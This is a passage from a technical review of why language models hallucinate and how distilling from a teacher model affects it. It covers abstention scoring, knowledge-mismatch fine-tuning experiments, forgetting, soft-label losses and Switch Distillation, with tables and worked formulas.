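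A model can therefore avoid hallucinating if it stops imitating its training text and abstains when it is unsure. Training after pretraining could teach this, but the usual right-or-wrong scoring discourages it. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

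Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. In the previous section's worked example, student A gave half as many wrong answers as its base model but would rank no higher on accuracy alone.

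The usual reward in reinforcement learning creates the same incentive more directly. "I don't know" does not match the answer key, so it earns −1, the same as a wrong answer.

This part of the argument shows which behaviour the scoring favours, but not how much of today's hallucination the scoring causes. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results.

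### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold, t, and subtract points for wrong answers so that guessing below the threshold loses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Setting c/(1 + c) equal to t gives the penalty c = t/(1 − t).

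For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The September 2025 paper prints 2, which does not match its own formula.) A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, and one that is 60% likely should abstain:

- At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.
- At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

AA-Omniscience's Net Score uses a threshold of t = 0.5, so a wrong answer loses 1 point. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because a model can then adjust to any value. If the threshold is hidden, one model may do best under a small penalty and another under a large one. They also want mainstream coding and science tests to use the rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while dozens of other tests reward guessing.

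The proposal works only if models act on the stated threshold. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that Kalai and colleagues later tested the proposal on four leading models. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Moon tested smaller open models, which are closer in size to a typical student model. The main experiment asked 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights the same 500 short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the instruction "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the stricter threshold lowered abstention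 by 5.5 points.

The models already abstained so often under the added instruction that the rate could not rise much further. Moon therefore ran another test, showing the models one of their own answers, telling them how likely it was to be correct, and asking whether to give it. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller version of this test, but how often they abstained on ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

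Adding a new scoring rule to the prompt is therefore unlikely to fix a small model's false answers by itself. The results leave open whether a model would learn to follow the rule if its training rewards used the same penalty. They also show that a model may abstain often because of how the prompt is worded.

### Internal signals of what a model knows

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that the answer is missing. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before each model wrote its first token, they compared its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention with its score for the most likely other token. The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

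The gap between the scores also partly indicated whether a question could be answered. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the gap ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then found that about 5% of each model's components affect whether it answers or abstains. Components in earlier layers push towards answering, while those in later layers push towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small separate program that read the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 points more often than the models themselves. Strengthening the abstention components, even a thousandfold, barely changed the number of wrongly answered questions.

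The questions in this study had no definite answer or lacked the passage needed to answer them. A question about an obscure birthday is different because it has an answer, but the model has not stored it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that are closer to that case. Those studies found circuits that recognise entities (particular people, places or things) and traced some hallucinations to these circuits misfiring.

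This could happen when the name is familiar but the fact is not. A model may have read a scientist's name hundreds of times and her birthday once, so recognising the name is poor evidence that it knows the date. That would fit the HalluHard result that models often abstained when asked about invented artworks and papers but guessed about real, obscure ones.

Moon also found usable information about ordinary factual questions. After a model answered, Moon asked it whether the answer was correct, recorded the probability it gave to "correct", and used questions with known answers to convert that probability into a realistic estimate of the chance that the answer was right. A program outside the model then released only answers with an estimated chance above 50%. This system answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models under the "I abstain" instruction answered 7%.

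The conversion did not transfer reliably between question sets. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a set that includes many obscure entities, the program scored worse at the 0.75 threshold than if it had abstained on every question. A developer who relies on such a signal needs labelled questions similar to those the student will be asked.

### What checked reasoning steps could change

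Verified reasoning steps are most likely to reduce errors like the miscounted letters, where the model has the information but handles it badly. A trace that spells out DEEPSEEK lets a verifier check each letter, and a student model can learn the procedure from it.

Training on checked reasoning steps seems more likely to reduce factual errors on the scientist questions than on birthdays, because a trace could state the deciding fact about each candidate before comparing them. More thinking cut the error rates of Claude and DeepSeek by more than 70%, but it helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all. Hu and colleagues suggest making models identify the deciding condition first, but they have not tested this, and none of their experiments trained a model on checked steps.

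A verifier for such traces would also need sources. Hu and colleagues compared ways of detecting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's errors about the scientists. A checker that could read both profiles ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 98.7% of the time. Methods that used only the model's internal activity or its uncertainty did so between 53% and 66% of the time.

Step checking still cannot supply a missing fact, such as a person's birthday. The developer could add such facts to the training text, but fine-tuning on new facts carries its own risk. Better reasoning also cannot answer a question that no feasible computation could solve, such as what is in an encrypted message when the key is unknown. Filtering the teacher's traces does not remove falsehoods that the student learned in its own pretraining.

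Filtering can preserve the tendency to guess. Suppose a teacher model has no information about the birthdays of 365 people, guesses a date for each, and gets one right. A perfect fact checker discards the 364 false dates and keeps the lucky one, which is indistinguishable from a recalled fact. If the filter also requires a correct final answer, it discards every trace in which the teacher answered "I don't know." The student then trains only on true statements, but none of its examples shows a model abstaining.

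## How training on a teacher's text adds false answers

A student trained on unchecked text can copy its teacher's mistakes, and a model can even memorise its own. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorised false statements from their own traces during post-training (the stages after pretraining). The effect remained when the test allowed them to abstain.

A student can also learn to hallucinate from true statements. Suppose a teacher correctly states an obscure chemist's birthday, but the date isn't stored in the student's weights. Training on this example may eventually store it there, but it also trains the student to answer questions about obscure birthdays with a specific date. When someone asks about another chemist, the student will be more likely to give a date whether or not it has stored one.

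According to the knowledge mismatch hypothesis, training a student model to output facts it has not stored teaches it to guess. Training it to reply "I don't know" to questions it could have answered can also teach it to withhold correct answers.

### A student trained on a larger model's answers

Wee and Baghdadi tested this in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) with two early open models, LLaMA 7B and the larger LLaMA 13B. Each model answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The researchers kept the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned one copy of the 7B model on its own edited answers and another on the 13B model's edited answers, and gave both copies 17,524 new questions.

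After five epochs (passes through the training data), the results were as follows.

| | 7B trained on its own answers | 7B trained on 13B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6,614 | 7,475 |
| Wrong | 426 | 1,134 |
| "I don't know" | 10,484 | 8,915 |
| Wrong among attempted | 6.1% | 13.2% |

The larger model's data led to more wrong answers after every epoch, with increases between 44% and 234%. It also led to more correct answers. In the table, the student trained on the 13B model's answers attempted 1,569 more questions, getting 861 more right and 708 more wrong. If each wrong answer cancels a correct one, as in AA-Omniscience's Net Score, this student did better after one, two and five epochs and worse after three and four.

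A perfect fact checker would have passed both training sets, because every reply was either correct or "I don't know". Checking whether a teacher's statements are true therefore can't remove this problem alone, and the developer also has to check whether the student model had already learned those facts.

Wee and Baghdadi point out a serious confound in their experiment. The 13B model got more questions right, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know". That alone may explain why the student guessed more often.

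### Varying only what the student knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed that confound in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on answers written by volunteers. Before training, they used GPT-5-mini to split the volunteers' answers into claims and write five questions about each factual claim. Qwen3 4B, not yet fine-tuned, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions led to an answer that supported it and at most two led to one that contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

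Becker and colleagues then built three training sets, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied the share of factual claims that the student model had already learned. They tested the resulting models by asking them for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 other people, places and things.

| Known claims in training | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, descriptions | Refusals, descriptions |
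|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

The student trained only on known claims refused to write 214 biographies, while the student trained only on unknown claims refused 4, although both were trained on the same number of refusals. This is good evidence that training on unfamiliar facts leads a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. A training set in which half the claims were unknown did about as much harm as one in which all of them were.

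Raising the share of known claims from 50% to 100% cut the unsupported claims in the biographies from about 6,500 to 2,500, but it also cut the supported claims from 4,268 to 2,679.

The experiment used one model, and its training answers varied somewhat in length and came from people rather than from a teacher model. A strong teacher may well state more facts that a small student lacks, but the experiment did not test this.

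Becker and colleagues found that training the student on its own text, to avoid teaching it claims it doesn't know, did not help. In the biographies, 34.0% of the claims had support, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The student's own text also contains hallucinations. Wee and Baghdadi had avoided this problem by replacing the wrong answers before training.

Another method in the comparison, UNIT-cut, removes claims that the student assigns a low probability. It raised the supported share of claims to 45.1%, while the number of supported claims fell only from 5,061 to 5,043. The student refused only 3 of the 500 biographies. Filtering out unfamiliar facts can therefore reduce false claims without making the student much less informative.

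### Copying the style without the knowledge

A student model that has learned to answer whether or not it knows the answer can still sound like its teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study of distillation, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's replies to a broad mix of requests. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students became no more accurate on Natural Questions, a factual test, and some got worse with more training data. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was entirely wrong.

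A narrower training set worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers similar to the factual test's, and students trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. A teacher's text can therefore improve factual answers, at least on similar questions. One likely reason is that familiar examples teach a model to retrieve knowledge it already has.

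### New facts can damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues separated the effects of training on familiar and unfamiliar facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times with different prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the answer in the data.

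During fine-tuning, the model learned known examples quickly and unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the corresponding share for unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is known and half unknown. When the model has learned all the known examples but none of the unknown ones, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown examples too, the figure drops to 36.4%. The coefficients apply only to this model and data.

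Training only on facts that were new to the model also lowered its accuracy on the facts it had previously answered most reliably. That accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of this harm. But keeping only the facts a student knows best can lower accuracy. Training on facts the model sometimes recalled gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for facts it always recalled and 39.2% for facts it rarely recalled. *PRISM* (2026) cites a related finding by Ghosal and colleagues that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can lead a model to give generic, plausible answers even when it has the right one stored.

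### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer open models. They defined hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their study measures forgetting.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were left out of training, accuracy finished at 96%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the same training lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on facts they had known beforehand, and by 18 to 19 points on facts they had recalled only some of the time.

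To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), which they placed in Greece. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, training on the blended names lowered its accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points, while training on the identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

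With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss was 2.1 points for identifiers and 10.3 for blended names. Replacing one piece of a blended name with random characters reduced the loss to 7.2 points, and replacing two reduced it to 3.8. The loss was larger for names whose internal representations in the model had more closely resembled those of real cities before training.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified account of memory, in which an update for one place spills over to similar places:

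change in Greece's score for Milan = change in Greece's score for Bergadena × similarity of Bergadena and Milan

Suppose the model scores Italy 0.5 above Greece for Milan, and training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1. If the similarity between Milan and Bergadena is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.7 and overtakes Italy's. If the similarity is 0.2, as it might be with a random identifier in place of Bergadena, Italy stays ahead. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores any change in Italy's own score. The correct answer has a smaller lead when the model recalls a fact only some of the time, which is consistent with the larger accuracy losses on those facts. This explanation predicts which facts will be most affected, but not how much accuracy will fall.

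Both sets contained equally many unknown facts, so the result counts against learned guessing as the explanation for forgetting. It is compatible with Becker and colleagues' finding that a student answered more often when it lacked the facts, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model had once answered correctly. A teacher's text could cause both guessing and forgetting. Most of that text concerns real names, so it is closer to the Bergadena case than to the identifiers.

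### Self-distillation and freezing parameters

Self-distillation reduced the forgetting. Here the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, not a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the student's next-token probabilities moved away from those of the copy:

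total loss = prediction error on the training text + distance from the copy's probabilities

Accuracy on held-out known facts then fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalties on changes to the weights were much less effective.

The other remedy was to freeze most of the weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

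| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Training on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This restriction was not strict enough for the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train just one of the several sets of weights in those layers.

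Kaplan and colleagues' test closest to ordinary distillation used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers from a stronger model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. Accuracy ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. In comparisons with the ordinary student, a judging model chose the self-distilled student's replies slightly more often and the attention-only student's slightly less often. The Alpaca test covered only one small model, and the researchers did not measure how often models declined to answer, so neither remedy has been shown to stop a student from guessing about facts it never learned.

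*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes the simpler remedy of adding a small number of known facts late in training. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that training on a larger teacher's probabilities improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts, so such training does not necessarily protect factual recall.

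### Distilled reasoning models

Long reasoning traces could reduce or increase false answers, because a student might use them to recall facts or only copy their form. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared released reasoning models with the models they started from, using SimpleQA and 17,944 TriviaQA questions. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after distillation.

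| Starting model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% | 35.2% → 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% | 34.7% → 31.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% | 34.2% → 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% | 36.9% → 35.2% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% | 48.0% → 46.0% |

The average score fell for all five models, but only the smallest lost more than 3 points, and two improved on TriviaQA. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), which measured errors against a source, also found that the effect depended on model size. Distillation increased factual errors in a student with 0.6 billion weights and reduced them only in larger students, starting at 1.7 or 4 billion weights depending on the teacher.

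In Yao and colleagues' comparison, models that were fine-tuned on traces and then trained with reinforcement learning did better. All four improved on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 to 4.0 points on TriviaQA. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, was also the teacher of four of the five distilled models. Models trained with reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on traces lost between 5.6 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA.

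### Flaw repetition and think-answer mismatch

Yao and colleagues blame two behaviours. One is flaw repetition, in which a model keeps returning to the same faulty idea in different words. When asked for a line from the series *House of the Dragon*, one model repeated variants of an invented quotation until it reached its length limit, and never gave an answer.

In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the trace. A distilled model reasoned that Freddie Keppard founded the jazz band the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". (The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

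A judging model checked wrong answers for both behaviours. Flaw repetition appeared in 9.7% of a distilled model's errors on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 5.6% and 5.8% for a model that had also had reinforcement learning. Mismatches appeared in only 1.0% to 1.7% of either model's errors, so the two behaviours leave at least 80% of the distilled model's errors unexplained. The paper is inconsistent about whether the distilled model had 7 or 32 billion weights, so size may account for part of the difference between the two models.

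*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found similar loops on questions that students had answered correctly before distillation but failed afterwards. It also found that students picked up overconfidence that their teachers had acquired from reinforcement learning, particularly on questions that required factual recall. Yao and colleagues' calibration results are consistent with this, though the increase in error was modest for one of the two distilled models they measured. Expected calibration error on TriviaQA rose by 1.5 percentage points for that model and by 7.3 for the other. They also tested whether the models' internal activity predicts correct answers, but this test adds little evidence because nine of its ten reported figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which looks like a copying error.

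### What the comparison leaves open

The biggest problem is that Yao and colleagues report accuracy, not a hallucination rate. Their grader separated wrong answers from questions not attempted, but they published only the share of correct answers. LLaMA-3.1-8B's 16-point fall on TriviaQA could therefore come from false answers, abstentions or unfinished traces.

The prompts also differed. Base models received three worked examples as plain text to continue, while chat models received the same examples in a user message. Some sampling settings varied too.

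The comparisons also had unequal starting points. Yao and colleagues compared the distilled models against base models, but they compared three of the four models that had reinforcement learning against versions that could already follow instructions. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which tests the effect of thinking before answering rather than the effect of training.

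Yu and colleagues conclude that these comparisons suggest hypotheses but do not isolate a cause, because the data, rewards and optimisation all change together. The apparent benefit of adding reinforcement learning is also disputed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Ng in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

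No one seems to have repeated the same experiment on models from 2026. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models about things that do not exist, but it did not isolate the effect of distillation, and a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. Other studies report different kinds of damage in distilled students. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found false steps in medical reasoning traces, and *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found invented tool calls.

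A cleaner test would be to train several copies of one base model, as Yu and colleagues recommend for comparing rewards. One copy would be trained on the teacher's full text and another on the same text with the facts the base model lacks removed. Both sets would contain the same number of abstentions. Researchers could then count wrong answers and abstentions separately, on questions the base model could answer and on questions it couldn't, to measure how much of the harm comes from forgetting and how much from guessing.

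## Choosing what the student learns from the teacher

A developer who has dealt with unfamiliar facts in the teacher's text still has to choose how the teacher will help the student. Suppose the question is when an obscure chemist was born. The teacher's finished answer is "3 March", but its probabilities might put only 40% on March and spread the rest over other months. A student trained on those probabilities could learn that the date is uncertain. If the student answers first, the teacher can mark the student's answer as unlikely. A teacher with a search tool can show the student how to look up the date instead of recalling it.

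### Forward and reverse losses

Ordinary training uses hard labels, which count the actual next token as right and every other token as wrong. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the right token. A soft label is the set of probabilities the teacher gives to all possible next tokens.

To train on soft labels, the developer needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

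forward loss = Σ p_T(v) × log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

reverse loss = Σ p_S(v) × log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The forward loss is large when the teacher assigns a token high probability and the student assigns it low probability. The reverse loss is large in the opposite case.

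A small student often can't match its teacher exactly, and the loss determines how the two differ. In this invented example, the teacher assigns about equal probability to March and May and almost none to June.

| | March | May | June | Forward loss | Reverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | – | – |
| Broad student | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

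The forward loss is lower for the broad student, even though that student outputs June 30% of the time. The reverse loss is lower for the narrow student, which rarely outputs June but assigns March a probability of 98%. Neither loss is clearly safer against hallucination, because the forward loss can favor a student that gives implausible answers and the reverse loss can favor one that is overconfident.

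### Soft labels and news summaries

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that hard labels cause overconfidence. For example, "physics", "maths" and "arts" could all reasonably follow "The student did well in", but a hard label treats only one of them as right.

They tested this on three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose teachers had between 13 and 70 billion. Each student trained on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, either with hard labels alone or with the teacher's soft labels added. The students then summarised news articles, and a detection model from Vectara scored how well each article supported its summary. The table gives the scores with hard labels alone and with the heaviest weighting of soft labels that they tried.

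| Student | CNN and Daily Mail articles | BBC articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 86.3% → 87.7% | 73.8% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 93.5% → 93.8% | 79.2% → 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% → 92.5% | 76.0% → 77.6% |

All six scores rose, but most of the gains are about as large as the variation between runs with different training settings. A second detector, which uses the model's attention patterns to identify hallucination, gave the soft-label students lower scores in three of the six comparisons. The Llama-2 student had also trained on answers written by its teacher, so soft labels were not the only difference in its comparisons. These results are weak evidence that soft labels help a student stay close to a source. They don't show whether soft labels improve factual recall, because the model was always given the article.

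### How uncertainty gets lost

Many developers don't have access to a teacher's probabilities, so they train the student on one sampled answer per question. If the teacher is guessing the chemist's birthday, the student trains on a single date, with no sign that another sample would have given a different one.

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) examines this with biomedical questions. Students trained on one answer per question produced a narrower range of answers than the teacher. In a separate test, however, 20 students all trained on the same fixed answers varied slightly more than the teacher.

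Using more teacher answers per question raised the average similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers from 0.319 with one answer to 0.353 with five, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Two methods of combining the five answers reached 0.365. These scores can't establish that the students hallucinated less, which is how Cui and Pei describe the result, because a wrong answer can be very similar to the right one, as "born on 3 March" is to "born on 4 March". Their models, GPT-2 and a smaller version of it, are also far weaker than the models developers use now.

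Sampling several answers to a question is still a useful way to find out where a teacher is unsure, and it takes little compute. If the teacher gives five different birthdays in five attempts, the developer has a good reason to leave the question out or replace the answer with an abstention. If the developer trains on all five, the student may learn to spread its probability over several dates, but it will still answer with a date instead of abstaining.

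### Better reasoning, slower recall

The clearest evidence on how soft labels affect factual recall comes from He and colleagues. Their student was an OLMo-2 model with about 1 billion weights. The developers of OLMo-2 have published its training data and intermediate versions. The teachers were OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights that had already learned to follow instructions.

The researchers used distillation at two different stages. In the pretraining runs, the student started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training runs, it started from a version that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and continued for another 60 billion. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller, better selection of text. Both sets of runs used the same mixture of web pages, encyclopedia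 articles, scientific papers, mathematics and instructions, so a difference in data can't explain a difference in results. The loss combined the text's own labels with the teacher's:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × KL loss

With α = 0 this is ordinary training, and with α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities. He et al. tried five values of α with both directions of the KL loss.

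In pretraining, a moderate amount of forward distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, reasoning again improved, but no combination of teacher, direction and α gave better recall than ordinary training. These are the mid-training results with the teacher with 7 billion weights and α = 0.5, averaged over six reasoning tests and three recall tests. The last row shows a mixed method, explained below.

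| | Reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Student before mid-training | 10.5% | 27.2% |
| Ordinary training | 26.1% | 30.3% |
| Forward distillation | 36.1% | 29.0% |
| Reverse distillation | 38.8% | 28.5% |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7% | 29.3% |

Recall rose in every run, so distillation did not make the student forget. The gain was 3.1 points with ordinary training but only 1.8 with forward distillation. The 1.3-point difference is small next to a 10-point gain in reasoning, and a developer who tested only mathematics would miss it.

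The 7-billion-parameter teacher answered 75.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the student before mid-training, so the teacher's lack of knowledge can't explain the shortfall.

### Why recall falls behind

He and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher's confidence, which they measure by entropy. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The teachers had much lower entropy on mathematics and instructions than on web pages and encyclopedia articles. The lower a teacher's entropy was, the more often its most probable token matched the one in the text.

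The researchers then sorted factual questions into fifths by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer, and checked which facts a student had learned through ordinary pretraining. The student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most confident, and 5% in the fifth where it was least confident.

This explains the difference between the two stages. A student trained from scratch has many easy facts to learn, and a confident teacher helps it learn them faster. By mid-training, the student has already learned most of these. The teacher gives only a vague signal on most of the facts that remain, and that signal partly replaces the clear one from the text, which contains the right answer.

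The effect is visible in the gradient, which determines how strongly a training step raises the student's score for the correct token. For the forward loss it is

push = (1 − α) × (1 − p_S) + α × (p_T − p_S)

where p_S and p_T are now the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the correct token. Suppose the student gives it 0.05 and the two losses have equal weight, so α = 0.5.

- Ordinary training (α = 0) gives a push of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.
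- If the teacher gives the token 0.2, the push is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55.
- If the teacher gives it 0.95, the push is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.925.

A confident teacher barely reduces the push on the student here, while an unsure one reduces it by over 40%. An unsure teacher also limits how much probability the student learns to give the correct token. With p_T = 0.2, the push drops to zero when the student's probability reaches 0.6, because the text's upward pull and the teacher's downward pull cancel. Above 0.6, training lowers the student's probability even though the token is correct.

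The formula leaves out temperature, a setting that flattens both models' probabilities before the comparison. He and colleagues used a temperature of 2, so the pushes in their runs differed from those the formula gives. They measured the pushes directly and found that, for the facts with the highest teacher entropy, the push was about half that of ordinary training.

A student that is less sure of facts could abstain more often and therefore hallucinate less. The experiment can't settle this because its recall scores count only correct answers.

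### Switch Distillation

If soft labels help where the teacher is confident and hinder where it isn't, the student should use them only in the first case. Switch Distillation, the remedy that He and colleagues propose, does this token by token:

1. The teacher computes its probabilities for every position in a batch of text.
2. The program ranks the positions by the teacher's entropy.
3. The 20% with the lowest entropy use the reverse loss, so the student imitates the teacher there.
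4. The other 80% use cross-entropy, so the student learns from the text itself.

The program averages each group separately and adds the two averages. Before any adjustment for temperature, this gives the confident fifth as much total weight as everything else.

With the 7-billion-weight teacher, this raised reasoning to 44.7%, well above either standard method, while recall stayed 1 point below ordinary training. The 13-billion-weight teacher gave the same recall and slightly lower reasoning, 42.1%. Choosing the 20% at random worked less well, so the teacher's confidence matters. The extra weight on those tokens also matters, since reasoning fell by 5.4 points when every token counted equally. Recall rose by about 1 point, which would bring it level with ordinary training, so a developer who cares more about facts than mathematics might prefer equal weighting.

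The Switch Distillation student kept its advantage after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scoring 50.6% on reasoning and 28.2% on recall, compared with 38.5% and 27.5% for the student that had ordinary mid-training. Recall had fallen in both students, but less in the distilled one. He and colleagues also repeated the mid-training comparison with a 360-million-weight student from another model family, SmolLM2, and found the same trade-off, though the results were noisier.

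These experiments used tens of billions of tokens of existing text. Nobody has shown that the same 20% rule would help when fine-tuning a student on a few thousand traces. Even there, though, a teacher's probabilities are probably a better guide to the next line of a calculation than to an obscure name or date.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

When a student is trained on the teacher's finished traces, it always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it continues from its own. That text can include mistakes, which the student has not been trained to recover from.

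In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher then scores each token of it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPOD*, give the usual score:

score = log p_T(token) − log p_S(token)

The student that reduces 16/64 by cancelling the sixes might give the word "cancels" a probability of 60%, while the teacher gives it 1%. The score is then log(0.01/0.60) = −4.1, and training makes that step less likely. If the student next writes a valid step with a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 90%, the score is +0.6. Training therefore corrects the student at the step where it went wrong, which a right-or-wrong reward for the final answer can't do.

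This resembles process supervision, except that the score measures the probability the teacher assigns to each token, not whether the statement is true. A false statement that the teacher would also have generated therefore gets a good score.

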